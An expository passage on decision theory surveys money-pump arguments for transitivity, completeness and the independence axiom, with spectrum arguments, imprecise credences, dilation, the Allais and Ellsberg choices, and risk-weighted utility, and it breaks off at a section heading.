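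We could use a coloured wheel instead, but Mongin replies that the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness, so a colour alone would not determine his preferences. This reply seems to fail, because we can apply dominance to the nine combinations of colour and fitness. With the mountains arranged like the cups in the table, each gamble is better than the next in one combination, which includes fair fitness, and equally good in the other eight. As long as he gives those combinations positive probability, the cycle returns. Mongin's objection still holds for someone who cares about the colours themselves, if no other device is available.

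Both solutions also assume that preferences are complete. Someone might find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but neither have a preference between A and C nor be indifferent between them. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson, 2016) argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can have such gaps, but works if they must be complete and can only be indeterminate. The pump against strict cycles does not need completeness, so the case against them is stronger than the case for transitivity as a whole.

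### A spectrum from agony to mild pain

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" itself can fail to be transitive. This is a claim about the value of outcomes, whatever anyone prefers. Their main examples are spectrum arguments. Imagine 26 painful experiences. The first is a year of agony, and each later one is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. The last is a mild pain that lasts 2²⁵ years, or about 34 million. Three claims about them are tempting:

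1. Each experience is worse than the one before it.
2. If X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
3. The year of agony is worse than the 34 million years of mild pain.

The first two claims imply that the mild pain is worse than the agony. This contradicts the third, since two things cannot each be worse than the other.

One response is to accept that the mild pain is worse. If we measure how bad an experience is by multiplying its intensity by its length, and intensity falls from 100 to 1 by the same proportion at each step, then each experience is about 1.66 times as bad as the one before, and the last is over 300,000 times as bad as the first. Someone who accepts this can say that nobody has a reliable intuition about 34 million years. But she must also accept that it would be right to torture someone for a year to spare him a mild ache that would last long enough.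 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses spectrum arguments together with Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a huge population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives.

Another response is to deny one of the steps. Even if doubling the length doesn't always make a slightly milder pain worse, some greater length might. If some length were enough at every step, then by transitivity some length of mild pain would be worse than a year of agony. So if no amount of mild pain is that bad, there must be a step where no length is enough. At that step, either the milder pain is better however long it lasts, or the two pains are incomparable once the milder one lasts long enough. The first possibility requires a sharp threshold between two pains that feel almost the same.

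### Incomparability and vagueness

The second possibility involves an unusual kind of incomparability. Someone who cannot compare careers in law and music can usually compare them once the law career is made bad enough, but here even a billion more years of the milder pain would not make the options comparable. In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) accept that incomparability or vagueness can block the argument, but argue that both solutions have further drawbacks.

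The two solutions are closely related. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, takes apparent incomparability to be vagueness in "better than", while Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, offers a model that allows both incomparability and vagueness. One example shows how either solution could work. Suppose there are 25 acceptable rankings of the experiences, each with a break at a different step. In the ranking with a break after the seventh experience, all the later experiences are better than the first seven, but otherwise each experience is worse than the one before. Each experience after the first is then worse than the one before it in 24 of the 25 rankings, yet the last experience is better than the first in all 25.

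If these rankings are ways of making "worse" precise, then no step is definitely false, although it is definitely true that one of them is false. If they are different rankings that reasonable people may hold, then each experience is "almost worse" than the one before. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) answer Parfit's argument in this way, saying that some populations in his sequence are merely almost better than their predecessors and that "almost better" is not transitive.

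Spectrum arguments resemble the sorites paradox, which removes one grain at a time from a heap of sand to conclude that a single grain is a heap. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that the two have different forms, but that at least some spectrum arguments still arise from vagueness, which may often be the most natural diagnosis. Vagueness explains why every step seems true. But each of the 25 rankings still contains a sharp threshold, and saying that its location is indeterminate will not satisfy someone who finds any such threshold incredible.

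### Denying that "better than" is transitive

Temkin and Rachels keep all the comparisons and give up transitivity. One defence of their view is that an outcome's value depends partly on the available alternatives. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that such dependence gives little support to intransitivity, because on its most plausible interpretations it is necessary but not sufficient for intransitivity.

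Nebel (2018) uses sequences that combine pleasure and pain to argue that accepting the cycles has worse consequences than losing transitivity. Suppose there is also a pleasant spectrum, from a year of ecstasy to 34 million years of mild pleasure, in which each experience is better than the one before. Start with an outcome that contains the year of ecstasy and the 34 million years of mild pain. Someone who thinks intensity matters more than any length of time should call this outcome good. Now replace the pleasure, one step at a time, with longer and milder pleasures, and then the pain with shorter and more intense pains. According to the step-by-step comparisons, all 50 changes are improvements. But the final outcome contains mild pleasure and a year of agony, which the same person should call bad. So at some step, a good outcome must be worse than one that is not good. Nebel finds this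 unacceptable and concludes that the cycles are only apparent.

A money pump cannot settle this dispute. At most it shows that a rational person does not have cyclic preferences. A conclusion about value also requires the premise that a rational person always prefers the better outcome, and someone who believes in cycles of betterness can reject that premise and choose by some other rule. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several answers to which experience in a spectrum to choose, and that none of them depends on whether "better than" is transitive. Even if the believer in cycles keeps the premise, the pump shows only that value would sometimes require irrational preferences, which would be unwelcome but would not make any of her comparisons false.

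An argument about gambles applies more directly to betterness, because it doesn't involve an agent who could lose money. Suppose that X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X, and that a wheel is equally likely to stop on red, blue or green. One gamble gives X on red, Y on blue and Z on green. The other gives Y on red, Z on blue and X on green. The first gamble has the better result whatever the colour, yet both give each outcome a probability of 1/3. So someone who thinks betterness can be cyclic must deny either that a gamble with a better result in every event is better, or that gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good. Mongin says the first principle, stated for preferences, is universally endorsed, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes the second when it describes a lottery by its probabilities alone. Gustafsson describes a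 similar conflict for cyclic preferences.

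## Completeness: incomparable options and imprecise credences

The money-pump argument for transitivity fully works only if rational agents have no preferential gaps, so completeness needs its own argument. Many theorists doubt that one exists. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory and found it hard to accept even as a norm.

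Completeness may demand less than it seems to, because an agent could have complete preferences without having thought about most pairs of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator has a method for finding the sum of each pair of numbers without storing every sum. The difficult cases are those where the agent compares two options as carefully as she can and still reaches no ranking.

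### The sweetening test

In a well-known example, someone can save either a Fabergé egg or her wedding album from a fire, and prefers neither to the other. If she still has no preference when a $100 bill is attached to the egg, she seems to have a gap in her preferences, as in the earlier case of the apple, the orange and the penny.

The test assumes that her preferences are transitive. Without that assumption, her answers show only that she has either a gap or intransitive indifference. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when such tests reveal incompleteness. They suggest that her answers reveal a problem for rational choice only if her preferences are complete. If she has a gap, she can still save something that no available option beats, and she violates no axiom except completeness.

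### Many utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent a gap, but a set of functions can. A is weakly preferred to B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. Suppose that two functions represent the preferences in the fire:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 6 | 3 |
| Egg with $100 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Album | 4 | 5 |

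The two functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so she has a preferential gap between them. They still do when we add $100 to the egg, though both rank the egg with $100 above the egg alone. She is indifferent between two options only if both functions give them equal values, and any sweetening that raises an option's value on both functions then breaks the tie.

An even chance of the egg or the album has expected utilities of 5 and 4 under the two functions in the table. Since each function ranks lotteries by expected utility, the preferences satisfy independence. In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a converse. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents them in this way, even if the preferences are incomplete. The set is partly arbitrary, since adding the average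 of the two functions to it would not change any preference.

Similar theorems exist for acts whose results depend on the state of the world. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, extends Anscombe and Aumann's theorem to incomplete preferences over acts with quantum consequences. An agent with incomplete preferences might rank consequences the same way in every state even if some of the functions that represent her do not, because her preferences include only the rankings that all of the functions share. To separate probabilities from utilities, Duarte therefore has to assume state-independence for each function as well as for the preferences.

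### A pump that permits a loss

Suppose the owner of the egg also has a gap between the album and the egg less $1. A dealer offers to swap her egg for the album. If she accepts, he offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. In the usual notation, she can go from A to B and then to A−. She has no preference between the options in either swap, so she may accept both offers and end up paying $1 for the egg she started with.

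This Single-Souring Money Pump is non-forcing, because she is also permitted to refuse either offer. It would also be a poor scheme for the dealer, who might only exchange an album for an egg.

Gustafsson nevertheless uses it to derive a rule of precaution. If she accepts both swaps, she knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free, so the sequence is irrational. He argues that if her preferences and credences are rational, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The second is not, because the free egg is no longer available and she does not prefer the album to the egg less $1, so the first must be. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she does later, so the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps the album. In general, an agent who can keep an option should not give it up for a later choice between a soured version of it and something she does not prefer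 to that soured version.

Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to the assumption that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. In our example, the swap to the album is better on the second function, and the swap back is better on the first, even at a cost of $1. She can therefore defend each swap using one of the functions she is undecided between, although both functions rank making the two swaps below making neither. Gustafsson replies that the irrationality of a sequence is of no practical use to an agent if she is not required at any moment to avoid it.

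The last step of the derivation is harder to accept. If she swaps the egg for the album and keeps the album, she ends up with something she considers no worse than the egg. She may have been certain from the start that she would keep it. Gustafsson answers that the argument doesn't depend on her credences. In his view, a tie-breaking rule would make the first swap safe only if it were irrational to depart from the rule, and that would violate decision-tree separability.

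### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent who follows the rule of precaution keeps the egg in the Single-Souring Money Pump. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump uses the same rule against her. It also assumes that if a gap survives a small souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other, so that she has a gap between the egg and the album less $1. She starts with the egg and knows that she will face up to four offers:

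1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg and end the bargaining.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to keep the egg and end the bargaining.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album for free, which also ends the bargaining.
4. If she refuses a third time, she can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. Working backwards:

- At the fourth offer, she has a gap between the egg and the album less $1, so she might choose either.
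- At the third offer, she can take the album for free. If she refuses, she might end up with the album less $1, and cannot end up with anything she prefers to the album. Precaution therefore requires her to take the album.
- At the second offer, the choice is effectively between the egg less $2 and the album. She has a gap between them, so she might choose either.
- At the first offer, she can have the egg less $1. If she refuses, she might end up with the egg less $2 or with the album, and she prefers neither to the egg less $1. Precaution therefore requires her to pay.

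So she pays $1, although she could have kept the egg for free. The pump is forcing because precaution requires her to pay. If her preferences are robust enough to withstand small payments, a longer series of offers can make her loss very large.

Without the rule of precaution, nothing forces her to pay. If she is certain that she would not pay $2 at the second offer, refusing the first offer leads to the album, and she has a gap between the album and the egg less $1. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles. They cite Gustafsson's book and his later paper in *Theory and Decision*, "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness", which also argues that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation.

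### Remembering what one turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the money pump for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false of advanced artificial agents. He proposes a policy that avoids the pump, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent with this policy may swap the egg for the album, but she will not then pay $1 to swap back, because she has already turned down the chance to keep the egg without paying. In the Precaution Money Pump, she can safely refuse the first offer. Having turned down the egg less $1, she will not accept the egg less $2. If she also turns down the album, she will not accept the album less $1. She therefore ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing.

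Sami Petersen develops a similar idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent first rules out every plan that leads to something worse than another available plan would, and every plan she considers exactly as good as one she has ruled out. She may then follow any remaining plan that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another remaining plan. Her preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive. Petersen assumes only that they contain no cycle of weak preferences in which one preference is strict.

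He proves several results about finite decision trees:

- If no chance events are involved, even a myopic agent with such preferences can avoid every loss that her preferences do not force on her. They never force one. This is compatible with Gustafsson's pump, because Petersen's agent does not follow the rule of precaution.
- A naive chooser who follows the rule never ends up with the result of a plan that was worse than another available plan. With chance events, this holds as long as their probabilities do not depend on what she plans to do afterwards.
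- A sophisticated chooser who uses the rule has the same guarantee even when the probabilities do depend on her plans. Whenever she might make any of several choices later, she considers each possibility separately and then picks the best resulting plan. Without the clause about earlier points, this method can fail.

These theorems show that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated plans, but they leave open whether it is rational to follow the rule. In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that once the agent holds the album, it should no longer matter to her that she could have kept the egg. The egg less $1 is not worse than anything still available, so she has no reason to rule it out. He classifies Thornley's policy as a form of resolute choice. He adds that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, since an agent could also avoid them by having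 complete preferences.

The policy is less demanding than other forms of resolute choice, though. The resolute candidate with cyclic preferences had to refuse a contract she preferred to the one she held, whereas Thornley's agent never has to choose an option when she prefers another that is still available. When she has a gap, her preferences do not determine her choice, and using her history is one way to decide. But if using it is only a convenience, she could ignore her history without being irrational, and her preferences would still permit the loss. To rule out the loss, the policy must be rationally required, and separability implies that it is not.

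### Does she come to act as if her preferences were complete?

After swapping the egg for the album, Thornley's agent refuses to pay $1 to swap back. An observer might conclude that she prefers the album to the egg minus $1. After enough choices, her behaviour might fit a single complete ranking, and the gaps in her preferences would then make no practical difference.

Petersen argues that this confuses what an agent does with what she was permitted to do. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the hay. Similarly, an agent who knows the decision tree may choose any of several plans at the start. Carrying one out does not give her a preference for it.

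That reply does not cover an agent who meets choices she had never considered. Petersen proves limits on how complete such an agent's preferences can become. They become no more complete unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how complete they can get, so some gaps always remain.

No finite record of her choices could prove that she has gaps in her preferences, because any behaviour fits some utility function over complete histories. But gaps can affect her choices between ordinary outcomes. After saving the album in the first fire, she might save the egg in a second. Someone with a fixed, strict preference for the album would save it again. An indifferent person might also switch, but the sweetening test would distinguish her from someone with a gap.

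### Gambles on incomparable prizes

Gaps also cause trouble in a single choice under uncertainty. In a case that Caspar Hare introduced in 2010, known as opaque sweetening, a fair coin decides which item the agent gets:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened | Egg | Album |
| Sweetened | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

The second gamble offers the same chances of better prizes, so a principle called Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it. But if the coin lands heads, she will not prefer the album and $1 to the egg, and if it lands tails, she will not prefer the egg and $1 to the album. She knows this in advance, so by a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality, she need not prefer the second gamble.

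They reject that principle. One defence of it appeals to what she would want if she knew how the coin had landed, but they argue that we cannot always defer to our better-informed selves. For example, suppose one gamble gives her the egg plus $1 on heads and the egg alone on tails, and another does the reverse. She knows that she will not be indifferent once the coin has landed, yet she should be indifferent now.

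They also argue that caring about outcomes supports the sweetened gamble. The egg might be worth more money, while the album has more sentimental value. Both gambles offer the same chance of getting the money and the same chance of getting the sentimental value, but the sweetened gamble adds a dollar. The set of utility functions in the earlier table also supports the sweetened gamble, because every function values it more.

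Lederman uses a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, which avoids the conflict with Stochastic Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Everyone whose preferences are complete should accept it. But suppose a consumer would not trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, because she has a preferential gap between each trade and keeping what she has. A lottery with an even chance of the two trades gives her, on average, one more apple and one more orange. If she values both fruits linearly, it seems she should prefer the lottery to keeping what she has. That preference would violate Negative Dominance, because she prefers neither of the lottery's outcomes to what she has.

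Lederman proves that, given natural assumptions about the variety of gaps, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence. He constructs a consistent theory that keeps gaps and Negative Dominance but gives up independence. Giving up independence would also mean giving up representation by a set of utility functions.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) turn this conflict into an argument against incomparability in value. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, and remain so if we improve the artist's life slightly. Two people face a choice between two lotteries. In the first, a coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. In the second, both become artists with slightly improved lives on heads, and both become bankers on tails. Each person has a better prospect in the second lottery, so the second lottery seems better overall.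 But each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that it is not better. We must therefore give up the incomparability, Negative Dominance, or the principle that what is better for each person is better overall.

Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, and Francis and Gustafsson offer a reason to do so. Suppose someone can choose between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If she values both money and holiday linearly, she could reasonably prefer the fixed package, even if she finds it incomparable with each possible result of the gamble. The example is persuasive because the fixed package is better on average in both respects she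 cares about. Giving up Negative Dominance lets a defender of incomparability keep independence, but she has to accept that one lottery can be better than another even when none of its outcomes is better than any of the other's.

### Sets of probability functions

Beliefs can be incomplete too. Someone who knows little about a new drug might have no exact credence in H, the proposition that it works. We can model her imprecise credence as the set of all probability functions that give H a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. She prefers one bet to another if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected value. We assume she values money linearly.

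In 2010 Adam Elga described two bets that she might be offered, one straight after the other:

- Bet 1 loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

If the probability of H is 0.2, bet 1 has an expected value of $10 and bet 2 of −$5. If it is 0.8, the values are reversed. She therefore finds each bet incomparable with no bet, and may refuse either. But the two bets together win $5 whether or not the drug works, so if she refuses both, she passes up a certain gain, even if she knew in advance that she would be offered both.

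But she is not exposed to a Dutch book. Peter Walley's condition of avoiding sure loss requires that no combination of bets an agent is willing to accept loses in every state. With finitely many bets, an agent satisfies it exactly when at least one probability function gives every bet she accepts an expected value of zero or more. Under that function, the total expected value of the accepted bets is at least zero, so they cannot lose money overall in every state. The bettor with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain fails the condition, since no function gives both a probability of at least 0.6. Our agent would pay up to 20 cents for a $1 ticket on H and sell one for 80 cents or more. She satisfies the condition because every function in her set gives these trades an expected value of zero or more. The condition concerns only bets she accepts, so it doesn't apply to her refusals in Elga's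 case.

What she does there depends on the decision rule she uses:

| Rule | An option is permitted if | Elga's bets, with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as any rival's | She accepts both |
| Maximality | No single rival is better according to every function | She may refuse both |
| E-admissibility | It is best according to at least one function | She may refuse both |

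Maximality is more permissive than E-admissibility. If she had to choose among bet 1, bet 2 and $2 for certain, maximality would permit the $2, because neither bet is better than the $2 according to every probability function in her set. But whatever the probability of H, one of the bets is worth at least $2.50, so E-admissibility rules out the $2.

A myopic agent who follows maximin refuses both bets, because each has a lowest expected value of −$5. An agent with foresight predicts that she would accept bet 2 if she had accepted bet 1, since the two bets together guarantee her $5, and that she would refuse bet 2 if she had refused bet 1. She therefore accepts both.

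The other two rules permit her to refuse bet 1 with the intention of accepting bet 2, which is the best plan if H has a probability of 0.8. They then permit her to refuse bet 2 as well. The structure is the same as in the Single-Souring Money Pump, with the certain $5 as A, nothing as A− and bet 2 as B. Under Thornley's policy, she would have to accept bet 2, since she has already turned down a certain $5. But someone with the same beliefs and the same money who had been offered only bet 2 could refuse it. People who disagree about separability will again disagree about whether that difference makes sense.

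### Paying not to learn

Maximin has a worse problem over time. Suppose a fair coin, unrelated to the drug, has been tossed, and every function in her set gives heads a probability of 1/2. She then learns whether the coin and the drug "match". They match if the coin landed heads and the drug works, or if the coin landed tails and the drug fails.

For a function that gives H a probability of 0.2, "heads and works" has a probability of 0.1 and "tails and fails" has a probability of 0.4, so the probability of heads given a match is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For a function that gives H a probability of 0.8, the probability of heads given a match is 0.8. If she learns that they do not match, the two values are swapped. Either way, her credence in heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, which is called dilation. Roger White argued in 2009 that dilation violates a version of Reflection,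 because she knows in advance that her credence will change in this way.

Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads, which she now values at $50. A dealer will tell her whether the coin and the drug match, and then offer her $40 for the ticket. She can pay $1 now to avoid both the information and the offer. Whichever answer she heard, the ticket's lowest expected value would be $20, so under maximin she would sell it for $40. She therefore pays the $1, since a ticket worth $50, less $1, is better than $40. She could have kept the ticket for free by listening to the dealer and refusing to sell.

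Maximality and E-admissibility allow her to either keep the ticket or sell it after hearing the answer, so they do not force this loss. But they allow the sale even though, before she heard the answer, keeping the ticket whatever she learned was better according to every function in her set.

Dilation occurs when an agent updates each probability function in her set on the evidence. Replacing the set with a new one causes different reversals. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç 2026) gives an example in which an agent's probabilities for high demand run from 0.3 to 0.7. A favourable signal, four times as likely if demand is high, changes this range to about 0.63 to 0.90. She can take 0.3 for certain or a gamble that wins 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. Under maximin, the gamble would be worth about 0.26 after the signal, so she plans to take the certain payoff if the signal is favourable.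 But if she then builds a new range around her updated best estimate of 0.8, such as 0.7 to 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.4 and she abandons her plan. Many statistical systems rebuild their ranges in this way as data arrive.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) show in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that the trouble with dilation does not depend on maximin. Suppose an agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on the drug working, and a bet on tails to an equally large bet on the drug failing. Many people have such preferences, because they know the chances for the coin but not for the drug. Suppose also that her preferences are complete and transitive before and after she learns anything, and are no longer affected by possibilities she has ruled out.

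If she learns that the coin and the drug match, the bets on heads and on the drug working always pay the same, and so do the other two. She is therefore indifferent within each pair. If she learns that they do not match, the bet on heads pays the same as the bet on failure, and the bet on tails pays the same as the bet on success. By completeness, there are two cases:

- She finds the bet on success at least as good as the bet on heads. Her original preference for heads over success then disappears or reverses whatever she learns.
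- She prefers the bet on heads to the bet on success. She then also prefers the bet on failure to the bet on tails, so her original preference for tails over failure disappears or reverses whatever she learns.

Elga and Gustafsson use this to build a pump like the dealer's, in which she pays at the start to avoid learning the answer. Paying ends the bargaining, so the argument requires no assumption about what she would do after an irrational choice, as in the Upfront Money Pump. The argument uses no probabilities, so it also applies to future theories of such preferences. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein had shown in 2009 that naive choosers with these preferences can end up with dominated results, but thought that sophisticated choosers avoid them. In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, the agent pays because she has foresight. She could still avoid the loss by resolving to keep her ticket,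 but this would violate separability.

The argument does not cover agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive, and a set of probability functions can easily produce either. The economist Truman Bewley counted one bet as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every function in the set, which gives transitive preferences with gaps. Justifiable preferences require this under at least one function. They are complete but can be intransitive. In Elga's case, bet 2 is at least as good as $5 and getting nothing is at least as good as bet 2, but getting nothing is clearly worse than $5. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a broader class of preferences that can violate both completeness and transitivity.

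An agent with justifiable preferences is indifferent between bet 2 and nothing, and also between bet 2 and $5. Gustafsson treats such indifference as a gap in the agent's preferences. The case against both kinds of agent therefore depends on the money pump for completeness, which in turn depends on the rule of precaution.

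## Independence: Allais preferences and choice over time

Even complete and transitive preferences may not fit expected utility. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since she now risks getting nothing either way. Each option in the second pair is a 2/3 chance of the corresponding option in the first, with nothing otherwise, so independence requires her to rank both pairs the same way.

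### The choices of Allais and Ellsberg

The French economist Maurice Allais put forward the best-known case in the early 1950s. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₃ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ because L₁ is certain to make them rich. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences. The first requires

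u($1M) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M),

so 0.11u($1M) must be greater than 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M). The second requires

0.90u($0) + 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0),

so 0.11u($1M) must be less than 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M).

The lotteries in each pair differ only on the first 11 tickets. On those tickets, L₁ and L₃ pay $1 million, while L₂ and L₄ give a gamble G that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers $1 million to G to choose L₁ and L₃, and anyone who prefers G to choose L₂ and L₄.

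Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 case concerns unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ball is drawn at random, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times, they choose the bet whose chances they know. No credences fit these choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse, since yellow adds the same probability to both bets. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

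### Frustration and fairness

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain prize may be very frustrated, while someone who never had much chance of winning will mind less. Getting nothing from L₂ is then a worse outcome than getting nothing from L₄. Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and that the extra frustration lowers utility by x. L₂ has an expected utility of 1.01 − 0.01x, so L₁ is better whenever x is more than 1, while L₄ still beats L₃ by 0.12 to 0.11. If $5 million has a utility of 2, however, x must be more than 9, so the frustration would have to lower utility by more than nine times as much as the first $1 million raises it.

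This defence doesn't cover everyone. A donor might make Allais's choices on behalf of a charity, knowing that she will never learn the result and so can't be frustrated by it.

Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than simply give it to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the toss has an expected utility halfway between the two, so it can't be better than both. Her preference seems reasonable, and expected utility theory can accommodate it if the outcomes include whether she was fair. But as with Maurice's holidays, the independence axiom doesn't constrain anyone's preferences unless we limit how outcomes can be redescribed.

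### Risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) instead allows people to care about how a lottery spreads its chances over good and bad outcomes. To evaluate a lottery, start with the utility of its worst outcome, then add each step up to a better outcome, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the value is

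u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that she might not get. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, her choices follow Allais's pattern:

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1 | 1 |
| L₂ | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
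| L₃ | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| L₄ | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

Moving from L₁ to L₂, or from L₃ to L₄, adds a 10% chance of winning $5 million instead of $1 million, which raises the gamble's value by 0.01 in both cases. It also reduces the chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point. This lowers the gamble's value by 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

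### Paying to avoid an offer

Nothing in this calculation looks like a mistake, so critics of Allais's pattern turn to sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

In Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, an agent prefers A to B but also prefers BpC to ApC. Buchak's agent is an example if A is the gamble G, B and C are both $1 million, and p is 0.11. Suppose that she holds $1 million and knows what a dealer will do:

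1. Before he draws a ticket, he offers to end the bargaining for $1,000.
2. If she refuses, he draws. If the ticket is one of 12–100, she keeps her $1 million and the bargaining ends.
3. If the ticket is one of 1–11, he tells her only that, and offers to swap her $1 million for G.

We can work backwards from the swap, which she would accept because G has a risk-weighted utility of (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and $1 million has a utility of 1. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore give her L₂, which is worth 0.9901. If her utility rises in proportion to money up to $1 million, $999,000 is worth 0.999, so she pays. She could have kept the whole $1 million by refusing both offers.

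The dealer can also exploit someone who makes Allais's choices but prefers $1 million to G. She starts with L₄, and if the ticket is numbered 1–11, he will offer her $1 million in place of G. She would accept, which would turn L₄ into L₃. Because she prefers L₄ to L₃, she pays him beforehand not to make the offer.

As in the Upfront Money Pump, paying ends the bargaining. The argument relies on the same premises as that pump, including decision-tree separability, and doesn't assume completeness or transitivity.

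But the Independence Money Pump works only against preferences that reverse. The axiom in the representation theorem also forbids preferring A to B while being indifferent between ApC and BpC, and someone with those preferences would refuse to pay the dealer. Gustafsson therefore introduces A−, a souring of A that she still prefers to B. A dominance principle makes ApC better than A−pC, and transitivity then makes BpC better than A−pC too. Since she prefers A− to B, her preferences contain a reversal. She might instead have a preferential gap between ApC and BpC, which only completeness rules out. The full argument for the axiom therefore depends on the money pump for completeness and its rule of precaution, but the case against Allais's choices does not.

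Another of Gustafsson's pumps works however the agent ranks $1 million and G. A coin toss will decide whether she holds L₂ or L₃, and the dealer will then offer to swap L₂ for L₁, or L₃ for L₄, for $2. If she would accept whichever swap is offered, she faces an even chance of L₁ or L₄, less $2. But an even chance of L₁ or L₄ and an even chance of L₂ or L₃ both give her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Swapping would cost her $2 without improving her prospects before the toss, so she pays the dealer $1 beforehand not to offer a swap.

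The same pump works against Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose the coin decides whether she wins on "black" or on "red or yellow", so that she has an even chance of winning whatever the ball's colour. After the toss she would pay to swap "black" for "red", or "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", but planning these swaps before the toss also gives her an even chance whatever the colour. Ellsberg had denied that such preferences lead anyone to choose dominated strategies. Gustafsson had already used sequences of choices against both patterns in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

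### Hammond and Green

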